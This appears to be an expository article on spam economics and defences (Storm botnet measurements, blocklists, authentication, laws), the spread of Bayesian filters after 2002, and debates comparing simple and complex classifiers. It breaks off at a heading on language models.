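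| Spam caught | Messages delivered | Expected sales | Income | Profit at $80 per million | Profit at $5 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 2 | $100 | $20 | $95 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 0.2 | $10 | −$70 | $5 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 0.02 | $1 | −$79 | −$4 |

Raising the share of spam that filters block from 90% to 99% cuts a spammer's income tenfold. The spammer who pays $80 has to stop, but the one who pays $5 still makes a little money and needs to send 19 times as much to earn the old profit. Better filters can therefore increase the amount of spam. John Scarrow, who managed Microsoft's anti-spam work, told Specter that spammers who once needed to send 50,000 messages to get a response now needed to send a million, and simply did so.

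The tenfold cut also assumes that everyone has the better filter. If 5% of mailboxes have no filter, and filters on the rest improve from blocking 90% of spam to blocking 99%, the number of messages delivered per million sent falls from 145,000 to 59,500, and income falls by a factor of only 2.4. It falls even less if people without filters are more likely to buy.

Raising the cost of sending email would reduce spammers' profits, as catching more spam would. Some proposals required the sender's computer to solve a time-consuming puzzle for each message, or the sender to make a tiny payment. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman explain that such schemes rarely got started because they work only once most people use them, and few people will adopt them before then.

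### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

Until 2008, nobody outside the spam trade had a well-documented figure for how often spam led to a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) obtained one for *Spamalytics* by infiltrating the Storm botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controlled remotely.

Storm had three layers. A few master servers issued instructions, "worker" computers sent the spam, and "proxy" computers passed messages between them. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which became proxies. As instructions passed through these machines, they replaced the links in the spam with links to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Storm would have sent the same messages to the same people anyway. The copy of the online pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error page when they tried to pay. The researchers counted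 each such attempt as a sale and excluded visits by automated programs, which made most of the requests to the site.

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | – |
| Accepted by a receiving mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 24% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
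| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

Storm's spam drew about 30 visits per million messages but only 0.08 purchases, or one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Graham had guessed that spam got at best 15 replies per million.

The 28 orders came to $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues had heard that hired delivery cost a little under $80 per million messages, which would have brought the cost of the campaign to over $25,000. A spammer working on commission would have kept only about half of the revenue, or $3.93 per million messages, so hired delivery would have had to cost about a twentieth of the reported price for the spammer to break even.

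Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, though, so it was presumably profitable. The researchers suggest that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves and so paid only to maintain their software. The pharmacy campaign targeted email domains in almost exactly the same proportions as the campaigns that spread Storm itself, which only its owners had reason to run. The researchers' machines handled about 1.5% of the network. Scaling their measurements up to the whole network gives pharmacy revenue of about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if Storm had sent spam continuously.

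All this rests on 28 sales in one campaign. A count that small is consistent with a long-run average anywhere between about 19 and 40, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rates to other spam. The two campaigns that spread Storm drew a much higher response. Their messages linked to a fake electronic postcard site, and one message in 180,000 to 265,000 led someone to download and run the program offered there, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one.

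Kanich and colleagues also added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists to measure how much spam filters let through. About one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo, and none at Hotmail. A university department's commercial filter, on slightly relaxed settings, let through one in 760.

If every recipient's filter had worked as well as Gmail's, only about 24,000 of the 348 million messages would have reached an inbox. Nearly half of those recipients would have had to click to produce the 10,522 visits, which is implausible, so most of the visitors must have had weaker filters or opened their spam folders. The delivery reports are consistent with weaker filters, because they included many small domains that seemed to have no effective defence. Storm could apparently make money from people without good filters.

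### Payments through three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked at where else the spam trade could be interrupted. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and bought goods from the businesses behind them. They studied spam advertising medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software.

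By then spammers mostly worked on commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, for "affiliate programmes" that ran the shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. In one example, the Grum botnet sent a Viagra advertisement on 27 October. The link used a domain registered in Russia, with a name server in China and a web host in Brazil. A site in Turkey took the card details, a bank in Azerbaijan received the money, and the tablets arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

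Most of these links were easy to replace. A new domain cost as little as a dollar, and thousands of hosting companies and millions of infected computers could serve a website. Banks were much scarcer. The 76 purchases for which the researchers obtained payment details went through only 13 banks, and three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, weighted by the amount of spam. To change banks, a seller had to pass checks that took days or weeks, and payment companies held back part of the money as security.

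The study identified a weak point but did not test the effect of attacking it. There is some sign that card companies later attacked it. One person in the trade complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm" and that on a couple of programmes a seller was lucky if half of the payments went through. Pressure on banks would reduce spammers' income without blocking any messages, even for sellers who reach unfiltered mailboxes. But it came years after users had begun to report relief, and it does nothing against spam that steals passwords instead of selling goods.

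### Blocklists and the reputation of senders

Blocklists had performed poorly in the years before Graham's essay, but one that Kanich and colleagues measured did much better. They downloaded the Composite Blocking List, which listed four to six million addresses at any time, every half hour for about two weeks. Of 40,864 Storm computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list. About three quarters of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions to send spam. Of those added later, half appeared within an hour and a half of such instructions.

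At most of the domains that Storm targeted heavily, computers delivered less spam after they appeared on the list. The researchers could not be sure that the list was the reason, because a domain's content filters might also have learned to recognise the campaign. Some domains accepted hardly any of the spam even before the listing, and others accepted as much after it as before.

Blocklists may well have stopped more spam than any other defence. Receiving servers accepted only 24% of Storm's pharmacy messages, so the rest never reached even a spam folder. Some failed because the address did not exist, and Kanich and colleagues did not separate the causes. Blocklists also work regardless of a message's wording, so images and misspellings do not help spam evade them, and refusing a connection takes far less computing than analysing a message.

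Blocklists can't stop spam from an address they haven't yet listed. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman describe spammers who bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour or so before blocklists added it. Others rented infected home computers, in one case for $3 each per month. Kanich and colleagues argue that blocklists encouraged this by forcing spammers to send through other people's machines.

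### Sender authentication and the bulk-sender rules

Authentication addresses a different problem, the forged sender. It now relies mainly on three standards. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes. DMARC connects these checks to the sender address the recipient sees, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails them.

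Microsoft released Sender ID, an early relative of SPF, in 2004, and by 2007 almost 40% of legitimate email complied with it. But at first spammers used it more than legitimate senders did, since a spammer can register a new domain and prove that the spam comes from there. Authentication stops spammers from using the names of trusted senders, but Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman stress that it was never meant to stop spam directly. It also lets filters learn which domains send good mail. A filter that trusts a bank's domain, for example, needs to verify that a message really came from the bank.

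The large providers have since made authentication a condition of delivery. Since February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo have required bulk senders to use all three standards, offer an easy way to unsubscribe from marketing mail, and keep the share of recipients who report their mail as spam below 0.3%. Gmail defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts.

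These rules may have made today's inboxes cleaner, especially by restraining legitimate companies that mail too much. They cannot explain the relief that Pew recorded by 2005, almost twenty years earlier. Kaspersky's figures hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, but this is not evidence against the rules, which affect how much spam providers deliver. Kaspersky counts how much is sent.

### Shutdowns, prosecutions and the CAN-SPAM Act

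On 11 November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California. By one estimate, the machines it hosted were responsible for 75% of the world's spam. Some organisations that tracked spam saw its volume fall by as much as half that afternoon.

No other defence has cut spam so much so suddenly, and the timing leaves little doubt that the disconnection was the cause. Volumes recovered within months because the operators moved their control servers elsewhere. In three months of 2010, Levchenko and colleagues collected 142 million web addresses from a single botnet, Rustock. The disconnection came more than a year after Pew's last survey, so it can't explain the earlier relief either.

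The timing fits the US CAN-SPAM Act better. It took effect in January 2004, when users' complaints were near their peak, and complaints had fallen by January 2005. The act set prison terms for some offences and required advertisers to let recipients opt out, but allowed them to keep sending until a recipient did so. A few large senders went to court, and Specter reports that spam seemed to slow for a while as breaking the law became more expensive. Bill Gates predicted in early 2004 that spam would be solved within two years.

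However, less than 7% of spam complied with the act in its first year, according to the security firm MX Logic, and less than 1% did in 2006, when the volume of spam more than doubled. When federal agents arrested Robert Soloway, whom they called the spam king, in 2007, a technologist at MessageLabs challenged Specter to turn on a computer the next day and "see if you notice a difference". Much spam was already illegal as fraud, and its senders could work from abroad. The act probably had more effect on advertisers who wanted to stay within the law, which would have reduced some annoying email but not the kind of spam that Storm sent.

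### Pooled reports at large providers

A provider with millions of mailboxes can stop a spam campaign after a few complaints. Suppose a spammer sends an advertisement to a million accounts at one provider, and one recipient in a thousand reports it. After the first 10,000 deliveries, the provider has about ten reports. If it then blocks the campaign, 99% of the copies never arrive, even if the wording contains nothing suspicious. A company with 2,000 accounts would expect only two reports, even after every account had received the advertisement.

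Real campaigns are harder to stop, because reports take time to arrive and spammers vary each copy. But a large provider has other sources of information. Hotmail, which had 285 million registered accounts in 2007, kept 130,000 special accounts to trap spam. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman thought such services had an advantage because they could quickly collect information from so many users.

The low inbox rates Kanich and colleagues measured at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail support this explanation, but in 2008 these three services accounted for only about 17% of the addresses Storm targeted. As more people moved their mail to a few large services, more of them got this protection, whatever algorithm the services used. This protection does not entirely replace content filtering, because providers also train their filters on the reports.

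### Why no study isolates one cause

The case for content filtering is still strong. In the TREC tests it worked without blocklists or shared reports, and at VHA, the hospital alliance, Bogofilter stopped 98–99% of spam after the administrators had removed every other filter. There is no comparable evidence that either blocklists or the law can keep inboxes nearly clean on their own. But neither the TREC nor the VHA results measure what share of the world's spam word-probability filters stopped.

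That share depends partly on how one counts. If a blocklist stops 80% of spam, a content filter stops 95%, and the two make their mistakes independently, 10 out of 1,000 spams reach the inbox.

| Order of the defences | Stopped by the blocklist | Stopped by the content filter | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist first | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Content filter first | 40 | 950 | 10 |

Most mail servers check the blocklist first because it uses fewer resources, so most blocked spam is logged under the blocklist. But removing the content filter would raise the number of spam messages delivered from 10 to 200, while removing the blocklist would raise it only to 50. Both ways of counting are reasonable, but the first ranks the blocklist higher and the second ranks the content filter higher.

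Kanich and colleagues found that Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages at the server, while Gmail accepted many of them and then moved them to the spam folder. Users of both services saw almost none, but neither result shows how much of the filtering was due to the sender's address, the wording or other people's reports.

A large provider could measure a defence's immediate effect by switching it off for a random sample of accounts and counting the spam that arrived. This wouldn't measure its long-term effect, because each defence has also changed what spammers do. Blocklists pushed them towards botnets, and content filters led them to vary their wording and send more. No provider can observe the spam that people would have sent if content filters had never existed. Comparing spam before and after a defence was adopted doesn't isolate its effect cleanly either, since people adopted Bayesian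 filters, better blocklists, authentication and new laws at almost the same time, between 2002 and 2005.

The attack on McColo, the pressure on banks and the bulk-sender rules came too late to explain the early relief, and too few senders complied with the CAN-SPAM Act for it to explain much. Filters and blocklists are the most likely main causes, with growing help from pooled reports. Word-probability filters were probably decisive for people and organisations that ran their own, as VHA did. For the much larger number who relied on a provider, these filters were one layer among several, and by 2007 the better providers were already replacing naive Bayes with other classifiers.

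## How the method spread after 2002: a case history

Hardly anyone ran a word-probability filter before Graham's essay appeared in August 2002, although researchers had published the method four years earlier and at least one free program already used it. Within seven months of the essay, several new free filters, SpamAssassin and the Mozilla mail program all used the method.

### Before the essay

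The oldest program in this history is Jason Rennie's ifile, whose copyright notice starts in 1996. It sorts mail into whatever folders the user has set up, and is not primarily a spam filter. Rennie's *I file with ifile* explains it with three folders, for spam, mail from friends and mail about the program itself. The program counts how often each word occurs in each folder, suggests a folder for every new message, and adjusts the counts when the user moves a message elsewhere. Rennie found that it worked better when it ignored most of the header, but Graham later found the opposite for spam.

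Other researchers preferred rules learned by computer. In *Learning Rules that Classify E-Mail*, Cohen (1996) compared learned keyword rules with a standard word-weighting method on personal mail. The two performed about equally well, but Cohen saw an advantage in the rules because people could read them.

On 23 June 1998 Microsoft applied for a US patent on a junk-mail filter that learns from sorted mail. Its five inventors included all four people who wrote that year's Microsoft paper. In the international version, *A Technique Which Utilizes a Probabilistic Classifier to Detect "Junk" E-Mail*, Horvitz, Heckerman and colleagues (1999) argued that most people would never bother to write their own filtering rules and that any rules they did write would go stale. Their filter would move spam to a folder and list the least certain cases first, so the user would have to check only the top few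 before deleting the rest.

Microsoft also included a junk filter in a public test version of its free mail program, Outlook Express 5, in late 1998, which led to a lawsuit. The filter sent electronic greeting cards from Blue Mountain Arts to the junk folder. According to The Register (1999), Blue Mountain first noticed the problem in November, just after Microsoft had launched its own greeting-card service. Microsoft (1998) replied that an independent laboratory had found Microsoft's own cards going to the junk folder too. The court still ordered Microsoft to tell Blue Mountain in advance about changes to the filter that might affect its cards, and to post a public warning that the filter could misplace legitimate mail. *Blue Mountain Wins Round Against Microsoft* reports that the court later replaced its temporary order with a preliminary injunction.

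It is unclear whether that filter used the researchers' method. Either way, the case showed that a large company could be taken to court over a false positive, even when the filter was optional and deleted nothing.

### From an essay to working programs

Slashdot linked to Graham's essay on 16 August 2002. The table counts the time from that day.

| Date | Event | Time since the Slashdot story |
|---|---|---|
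| 19 August 2002 | Two programmers post code based on the essay | 3 days |
| 29 August | Bogofilter reaches version 0.5 | 13 days |
| 5 September | SpamBayes becomes a separate project | 20 days |
| 22 September | First release of POPFile | 37 days |
| January 2003 | Spam conference at MIT | 5 months |
| February 2003 | SpamAssassin 2.50 adds a Bayesian component | 6 months |
| March 2003 | Mozilla 1.3 includes a Bayesian junk filter | 7 months |

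Slashdot's *Paul Graham on Fighting Spam* (2002) drew 690 comments. One reader wrote that the idea "sounds so obvious now", and another wrote that SpamAssassin already did much the same. A third wanted it in the next version of Mozilla's mail program. The developers of Mailman, a program that runs mailing lists, were also divided. One wrote "Damn, I wish I'd thought of this", but *Anti-spam "killer app"?* (Lawrence, 2002) replied that the method was only a finer-grained scoring system and that spammers would respond by imitating real mail more closely.

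These people had only a description of Graham's filter, so anyone who wanted one like it had to write it themselves. Graham had written the filter to try out Arc, a programming language he was designing. He told Haskins (2004), who interviewed him for a system administrators' magazine, that he had not released the filter because Arc was unreleased, so nobody could have run it.

Several people did so at once. A programmer who signed as dws posted a partial version on 19 August, and a SpamAssassin developer posted similar code to that project's mailing list the same day. In the exchange that followed, dws reported in *Bayesian filtering code to play with* (2002) that counting words in capitals separately had halved the number of missed spams. The SpamAssassin developer tried this change and saw no difference, but was already planning to add Bayesian filtering to SpamAssassin.

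Eric Raymond, a well-known advocate of open-source software, wrote Bogofilter. By 21 August 2002 he was tuning it for sites that handled 100,000 messages a day (Raymond, 2002). In *bogofilter* (2002), the release notice for version 0.5, Raymond stresses its fast algorithms and its use of C, a language suited to programs that need to run fast.

SpamBayes grew out of Peters' experiments, which had been kept in a little-visited part of the Python language's source code. Warsaw (2002), in *New `spambayes' project on SourceForge*, announced that the project was moving to a public site for open-source software, in the hope that others would test the method and connect it to mail programs.

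POPFile was easier for ordinary users to add to their existing email setup. It ran between the mail program and the mail server and put its classification of each message in the subject line, so it worked with almost any mail program. Users corrected its mistakes on a web page. When Slashdot readers discussed POPFile in November, one was already using Bogofilter "to good effect", and another was evolving a spam filter as homework for a graduate course.

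Many of these programmers met at the conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its website invited people writing filters to "get together and compare notes". Almost 600 people came, more than the room could hold, according to MIT Technology Review's *spam wars*. One speaker asked why such bright people were spending their time blocking advertisements for penis enlargement. Some critics complained that the talks covered little besides filtering, but Graham pointed out that the website had announced a conference on filtering.

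Mozilla credited its junk filter directly to Graham's essay. Its developers designed the program to accept several kinds of filter, but at first it had only the Bayesian one, which users trained by marking messages. This brought the method to people who would never have installed a separate filter. One Slashdot reader had predicted that 99.9% of computer users would never install one.

### Apple, Microsoft and AOL

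Apple must have developed its learning spam filter independently of the essay. It released Mac OS X 10.2 in August 2002, about a week after the Slashdot story, and the system's Mail program already included a junk filter that learned from the user's corrections. Rather than naive Bayes, the filter used latent semantic analysis, which compares messages by which words tend to occur in the same texts.

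Microsoft put a filter based on its own research into MSN 8, its subscription internet service, in October 2002, and into Outlook 2003 a year later. In version 9.0, released in 2003, AOL introduced filters that adapted to individual members.

Graham's influence was therefore clearest in free software. Massey, Thomure and colleagues, who were writing free filters themselves, reported in *Learning Spam* (2003) that his article first brought machine-learning filters to wide attention among open-source programmers. The big companies would probably have shipped learning filters at about the same time without his article.

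### Testing the explanations for the four-year gap

#### Early filters were too inaccurate

Graham learned of the 1998 papers only after the Slashdot story. He thought the method had not already been widely adopted because the early filters did not work well enough. Pantel and Lin's filter marked more than 1% of legitimate mail as spam, and Graham later told Haskins that such results had led people to conclude "that filtering wasn't a viable option".

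This could explain why someone who read the papers did nothing about them, but it can't explain the behaviour of people who, like Graham at first, had never heard of them. The filters in use at the time were often no better than naive Bayes. Microsoft supplied Outlook 2000 with keyword patterns that did worse than naive Bayes in tests, although its own researchers had already found in 1998 that their filter "readily outperformed" an existing set of rules.

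The first filters to follow the essay were not especially accurate. The Linux news site LWN tested Bogofilter for *LWN.net Weekly Edition for September 12, 2002* (2002), using 2,705 spam and 295 legitimate messages sent to its own address.

| Filter | Spam missed, of 2,705 | Legitimate mail lost, of 295 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 250 | 2 | 11,900 seconds |
| Bogofilter, trained on 15% of the messages | 517 | 0 | 108 seconds |
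| Bogofilter, trained on all the messages | 94 | 0 | 134 seconds |

The last row is not a fair test, because Bogofilter had already learned from every message it was classifying. After a more realistic amount of training, it missed twice as much spam as SpamAssassin. It lost no legitimate mail while SpamAssassin lost two messages, but a difference that small means little with only 295 messages. It was also about 110 times as fast, partly because SpamAssassin was written in a slower language. LWN called it surprisingly effective for such a new program. People were evidently willing to adopt and improve a filter that was less accurate than the one they had, so poor accuracy was at most part of the reason for the delay.

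#### Spam was not yet bad enough

By rough estimates, spam's share of email quadrupled between 1998 and 2003. By September 2002, LWN's public address was receiving nine spams for each real message. Few people in 1998 had as strong a reason to collect and sort mail to train a filter.

The timing of other filters supports this explanation. In *Another paper*, armijn (2002) told LWN's readers about a paper presented at a conference in the Netherlands that year. It described a self-learning filter that compared each new message with the most similar old ones. Bill Yerazunis already had a working version of CRM114, and Apple and Microsoft were preparing their own filters. Several groups arrived at learning filters within about a year, apparently independently, most likely because they all faced the same rapid growth in spam.

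This doesn't explain the whole delay. Some people received a lot of spam in 1998, including the Microsoft user whose week of mail was one fifth spam. A filter would have helped them, but perhaps there were too few of them to support a project.

#### There was no free program

A free learning program, ifile, already existed. One of the Slashdot commenters used it to sort spam into about eight folders, and it had learned to put unwanted mail in Korean, Russian and other languages into a separate folder. But ifile was a general tool for sorting mail, which users trained by typing commands, and people looking for a spam filter could easily have missed it. They lacked a free learning program presented as a spam filter.

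#### Microsoft held a patent

The US patent office granted Microsoft's patent in December 2000, so it was already in force when Raymond, Peters and Graham-Cumming released their programs. Haskins mentioned Microsoft's patents when asking Graham why the idea had taken off only in 2002, but Graham's answer did not address them. The patent may have discouraged some companies, but there is no sign that it delayed free software.

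#### Only researchers read the research

There is good evidence for this explanation. Two days after the Slashdot story, Weisgerber (2002), in *Re: SPAM: Bayesian filtering*, supposed that many people had thought of the idea, but reported never having heard of anyone "actually sitting down and doing the work". Researchers had by then been publishing such work for four years. Graham had spent months writing spam filters without coming across their papers, and learned of them from his readers.

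Microsoft is the exception, since its own staff had written one of the papers. It had the method, the programmers and millions of users. It may have been slow to act because demand was low in 1998. The Blue Mountain case may also have made it more cautious, though no document shows this.

#### Programmers liked writing rules

Graham wrote that he did not know why he had avoided statistics for so long, but he thought he had become addicted to spotting the features of spam himself, "as if I were playing some kind of competitive game with the spammers". Hand-written rules are also rewarding at first, because the first few catch most spam.

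Many Slashdot readers had the same habit. One commenter on a story about letting a program find the signs of spam recommended blocking every email whose text was encoded in base64, which is normally used for attachments. Another proposed a decoy address to collect spam for comparison, and a third had written a huge set of scoring rules before discovering SpamAssassin.

The programmers' preference for rules can't have been a strong obstacle, because many of them changed their minds within days of reading a clear alternative. It probably mattered in combination with the unread research. The people best able to build a learning filter were busy with rules that worked fairly well, and nobody had shown them anything better. As spam increased, the rules' performance became less acceptable.

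### What people thought a spam filter needed

In 1998 Sahami and colleagues called their naive Bayes filter, which used the simplest classifier they discussed, "mature enough for deployment". Sources from the time give little support for the popular story that experts expected spam to require sophisticated machine learning until a programmer showed that simple word counts were enough.

They expected more complex methods to do better. They planned to try support vector machines and Bayesian models with weaker independence assumptions, and Microsoft's patent application lists a modified support vector machine as an example of a suitable classifier. But they presented these methods as improvements to a filter that already worked.

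People outside research mostly doubted that any filter could judge content well. In *Paul Graham provides stunning answer to spam e-mails*, a column for the trade magazine InfoWorld, Livingston (2002) called most filters "ineffective at best, and brain-dead at worst". One that Livingston had tested shut down the computer whenever it met the word "bomb", which stopped students from reading about the Unabomber. Livingston had favoured suing spammers instead. Graham's essay surprised such readers because it described a filter that made almost no mistakes, and the filter's complexity hardly mattered to them.

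Some people did find the simplicity surprising. *LWN.net Weekly Edition for September 12, 2002* remarked that challenging SpamAssassin with such a simple technique looked at first like "a losing battle". SpamAssassin's strength was its large set of hand-written tests, so LWN was comparing word counts with years of human effort, not with advanced machine learning.

Graham asked how much of a human reader's work a program could do "short of AI", and expected fairly simple algorithms to be enough. He was arguing mainly against the filtering rules he had written earlier, and against people who had given up on filtering by content.

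### Why the method spread so fast

#### A recipe anyone could rebuild and test

Graham told Haskins the algorithm was so simple that sceptics could try it themselves. Code appeared in three days, which supports his claim. Two programmers needed only the essay to build versions they could compare.

Testing was just as easy, because people already had the data on their computers. Weisgerber had been saving spam since September 1999 and had about 7,800 messages ready for training. Anyone with such a collection could test the method on their own mail in an evening, without buying anything or changing how they received email.

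In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that new practices spread faster if they are clearly better than the old ones, fit people's habits, are simple, can be tried on a small scale and have results that others can see. Spam filters are easy to try on a small scale, but their results are hard for others to see because a clean inbox is normally visible only to its owner.

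This makes publicity more important. Graham gave two memorable numbers, 99.5% of spam caught and no false positives, and other people repeated them. Livingston's column appeared four days after the Slashdot story and presented them as established, with no sign of a test. Graham's reputation also helped. Slashdot introduced him as "the Lisp Guru", and his filter got far more attention than ifile or the Dutch conference paper had. No one can say how widely the same method would have spread if an unknown author had published it.

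#### No need to wait for anyone else

A filter on a user's own computer does not depend on other people having one. It may work better when few people do, since spammers then have little reason to adapt to it.

Payment and puzzle schemes, by contrast, need wide adoption before they work. If 5% of senders attach a solved puzzle to their messages, a recipient who accepts only those messages loses 95% of legitimate mail. The puzzles don't help a recipient who accepts everything. Even Microsoft did not build puzzles into Outlook until the 2007 version.

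The Slashdot discussion included a scheme between these extremes. One reader, who received close to 1,000 spams a day, had written a program that asked every unknown sender for confirmation and delivered the message only if the sender replied. The program had cleared the reader's inbox within a week. Others objected that online shops would not answer the request, so order confirmations would never arrive, and that if everybody used such a program, anyone who posted to a large mailing list might get 2,000 requests. The scheme works for one person because that person's correspondents do the extra work, which a Bayesian filter does not require, and it gets worse as more people adopt it.

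#### A button that produced training mail

The delete-as-spam button mattered to ordinary users, but it came too late to explain the first wave of adoption. Early Bogofilter users had to collect their own training mail, and Raymond estimated that the program needed about 1,000 messages before it worked well. LWN expected many people to find this frustrating.

Tom Dean, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brown University, saw the same difficulty two weeks after the Slashdot story. In *You've Got (Junk) Email*, Dean (2002) wrote that a user might have to mark several thousand messages and would not want to take the trouble. Massey and colleagues later found that the methods they tested needed 100 to 1,000 messages to reach their full accuracy, which was fewer than Dean had feared but still a lot to ask of a new user.

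Dean compared the learning part of such a product to the raisins in raisin bread. Most of the program is needed to read mail formats, work with the mail program and interact with the user. Graham's essay supplied the learning part, and programmers could write a rough version of the rest themselves. Everyone else had to wait for programs like POPFile and Mozilla, in which marking a message as junk also trained the filter.

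## Simple and complex text classifiers compared, up to 2026

Bayesian spam filters are a popular example of simple statistics doing a job that seemed to need something more sophisticated. The example supports a general rule only if simple classifiers also compare well with complex ones on other kinds of data, and statisticians were already arguing about that in 2006.

### Why the first simple model gets most of the gain

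In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that newer classifiers had brought much less practical benefit than people generally claimed. Hand picked ten data sets at random. On each, he compared the best result he could find in the literature with linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that adds up weighted features. On one data set, always guessing the most common class gives an error rate of 76.0%. The linear method lowers this by 67.7 percentage points, to 8.3%, and the best method lowers it by 74.6 points, to 1.4%. The linear method therefore achieves 91% of the best method's improvement. Across all ten data sets, this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

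One reason is that clues overlap. Suppose each clue has a correlation of τ with the quantity to be predicted and ρ with every other clue. Hand's formula then simplifies to

share of the variation that d clues explain = d × τ² ÷ (1 + (d − 1) × ρ)

With τ = 0.5 and unrelated clues (ρ = 0), each clue explains 25%, so four explain everything. With ρ = 0.9, one clue still explains 25%, but two explain only 26.3%, and adding more can never raise the total above 27.8%. The words in an advertisement are correlated in much the same way.

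The argument is about what usually happens, and exceptions are easy to construct. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, described four equally good clues whose errors cancel out only when all four are added. One clue explains 3% of the variation, two explain 11%, three explain 24% and four explain 100%. Stine agreed that simple models achieve a lot, but wanted more evidence from real applications.

Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, compared decision trees that ask one question about each example with trees that ask two. The first question improved accuracy more than the second on nine of 15 data sets, the second improved it more on four, and neither helped on the other two. Holte recommended starting with the simplest classifier and moving to a more complex one only if the results are unacceptable.

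### Two ways to compare the remaining errors

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, accepted most of Hand's premises but interpreted his table differently. On the data set above, the linear method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method, and on six of the ten data sets it makes at least 45% more. Friedman wrote that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to handle the misdirected mail.

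These two measures can give very different results for spam filters. If 10,000 spams arrive, a filter that catches 99% lets through 100, and one that catches 99.9% lets through 10. The first filter achieves about 99% of the second's gain by Hand's measure (9,900 catches against 9,990), but makes ten times as many errors by Friedman's.

Which measure matters more depends on the scale. A user who receives 40 spams a day would see about three a week with the first filter and one every 25 days with the second, a small improvement. If a large provider received 14.4 billion spams a day, the first filter would let through 144 million of them and the second 14.4 million.

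In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that both ways of counting were right, and that the ratio of errors might suit the zip code example. But he would not put much trust in a reduction in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% in a field where conditions change quickly, because a slight shift could cause errors much larger than that difference.

### Whether the later gains survive change

Hand's main example of such a shift comes from a British bank. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 of the bank's first 5,000 borrowers to predict who would fail to repay a two-year loan. The tree did better at first, but its lead had begun to fade by about the 40,000th borrower. The bank could not have started using either classifier until about that point, because it had to wait two years to learn who had repaid.

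Lenders seem to have drawn the same conclusion from experience. Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, wrote in *Comment* (2006) that lenders kept using simple regression models even though a more accurate method would have been worth a great deal to them. When a lender began using a model, the oldest data behind it were commonly three years old, and the model might then stay in use for another three years or more.

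Spam changes faster than borrowers do, but corrections also arrive much faster. A user can mark a missed spam message within hours, so a complex filter can relearn the details before they go completely out of date. Friedman also pointed out that change can hurt older methods. Most modern classifiers have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and a user who expects change can choose a looser fit.

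Wrong labels also limit the gains from a better model. Suppose people mislabel 3% of both spam and ham, about the rate at which Hotmail users misjudged their own mail. Even a type of message that is always spam will then be labelled spam only 97% of the time. A model that fitted these labels perfectly would never assign a probability above 97%, so a filter that blocked only messages above 99% would block nothing. An engineer who knows about the mislabelling can lower the threshold, but Hand was concerned about people who don't know. He added that such errors make the details of a complex model harder to estimate. Friedman agreed that good training data usually matters more than the choice of classifier.

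### More data or a better algorithm

A simple method can also beat a complex one because it has more training data. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text contains the right answers, so nobody had to label examples by hand. Earlier studies of this task had used at most a million words of text, and Banko and Brill used a billion. They tried naive Bayes and three other methods, and accuracy was still rising at a billion words.

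A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (Banko and Brill), compared five methods, none of them naive Bayes. The worst of them, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best of them trained on 1 million words.

The choice of algorithm still mattered, although people sometimes summarise this result as "more data beats better algorithms". A very simple program that looked only at the words on either side of the gap was among the best when trained on a million words and the worst when trained on a billion. Banko and Brill examined a sample of the errors that one of the better methods made after training on a billion words. More data might have fixed 57% of them. Another 42% came from sentences such as "It's like you're king of the hill", where the nearby words that the program used were not enough to identify the missing word.

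Labels a program makes for itself are a poor substitute for correct ones. Banko and Brill trained ten naive Bayes classifiers on a million words, let them label more text, and kept the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% as they added this text, but fell to 95.9% with still more. Training on the full billion-word corpus with correct labels gave 98.8%. A spam filter that trains on its own classifications could have the same problem.

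In 2009, the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made a broader case for data in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They wrote that in speech recognition and translation, simple models with a lot of data consistently beat more elaborate models with less. They cited a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. It did badly with thousands of pictures and quite well with millions.

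They thought document classification was at a disadvantage, because people do not routinely sort documents and so leave no large supply of labelled examples. Spam is an exception, because users supply labels by pressing the junk button. But the rule compares a simple model that has more data with a complex one that has less. Where both have the same large collection, as at Hotmail, the more complex method may well do better.

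Halevy and colleagues also advised learning from unlabelled text, because there is much more of it than labelled text. Large language models do this on an enormous scale, so they can sort texts into categories from written instructions, without labelled examples.

### Naive Bayes against language models

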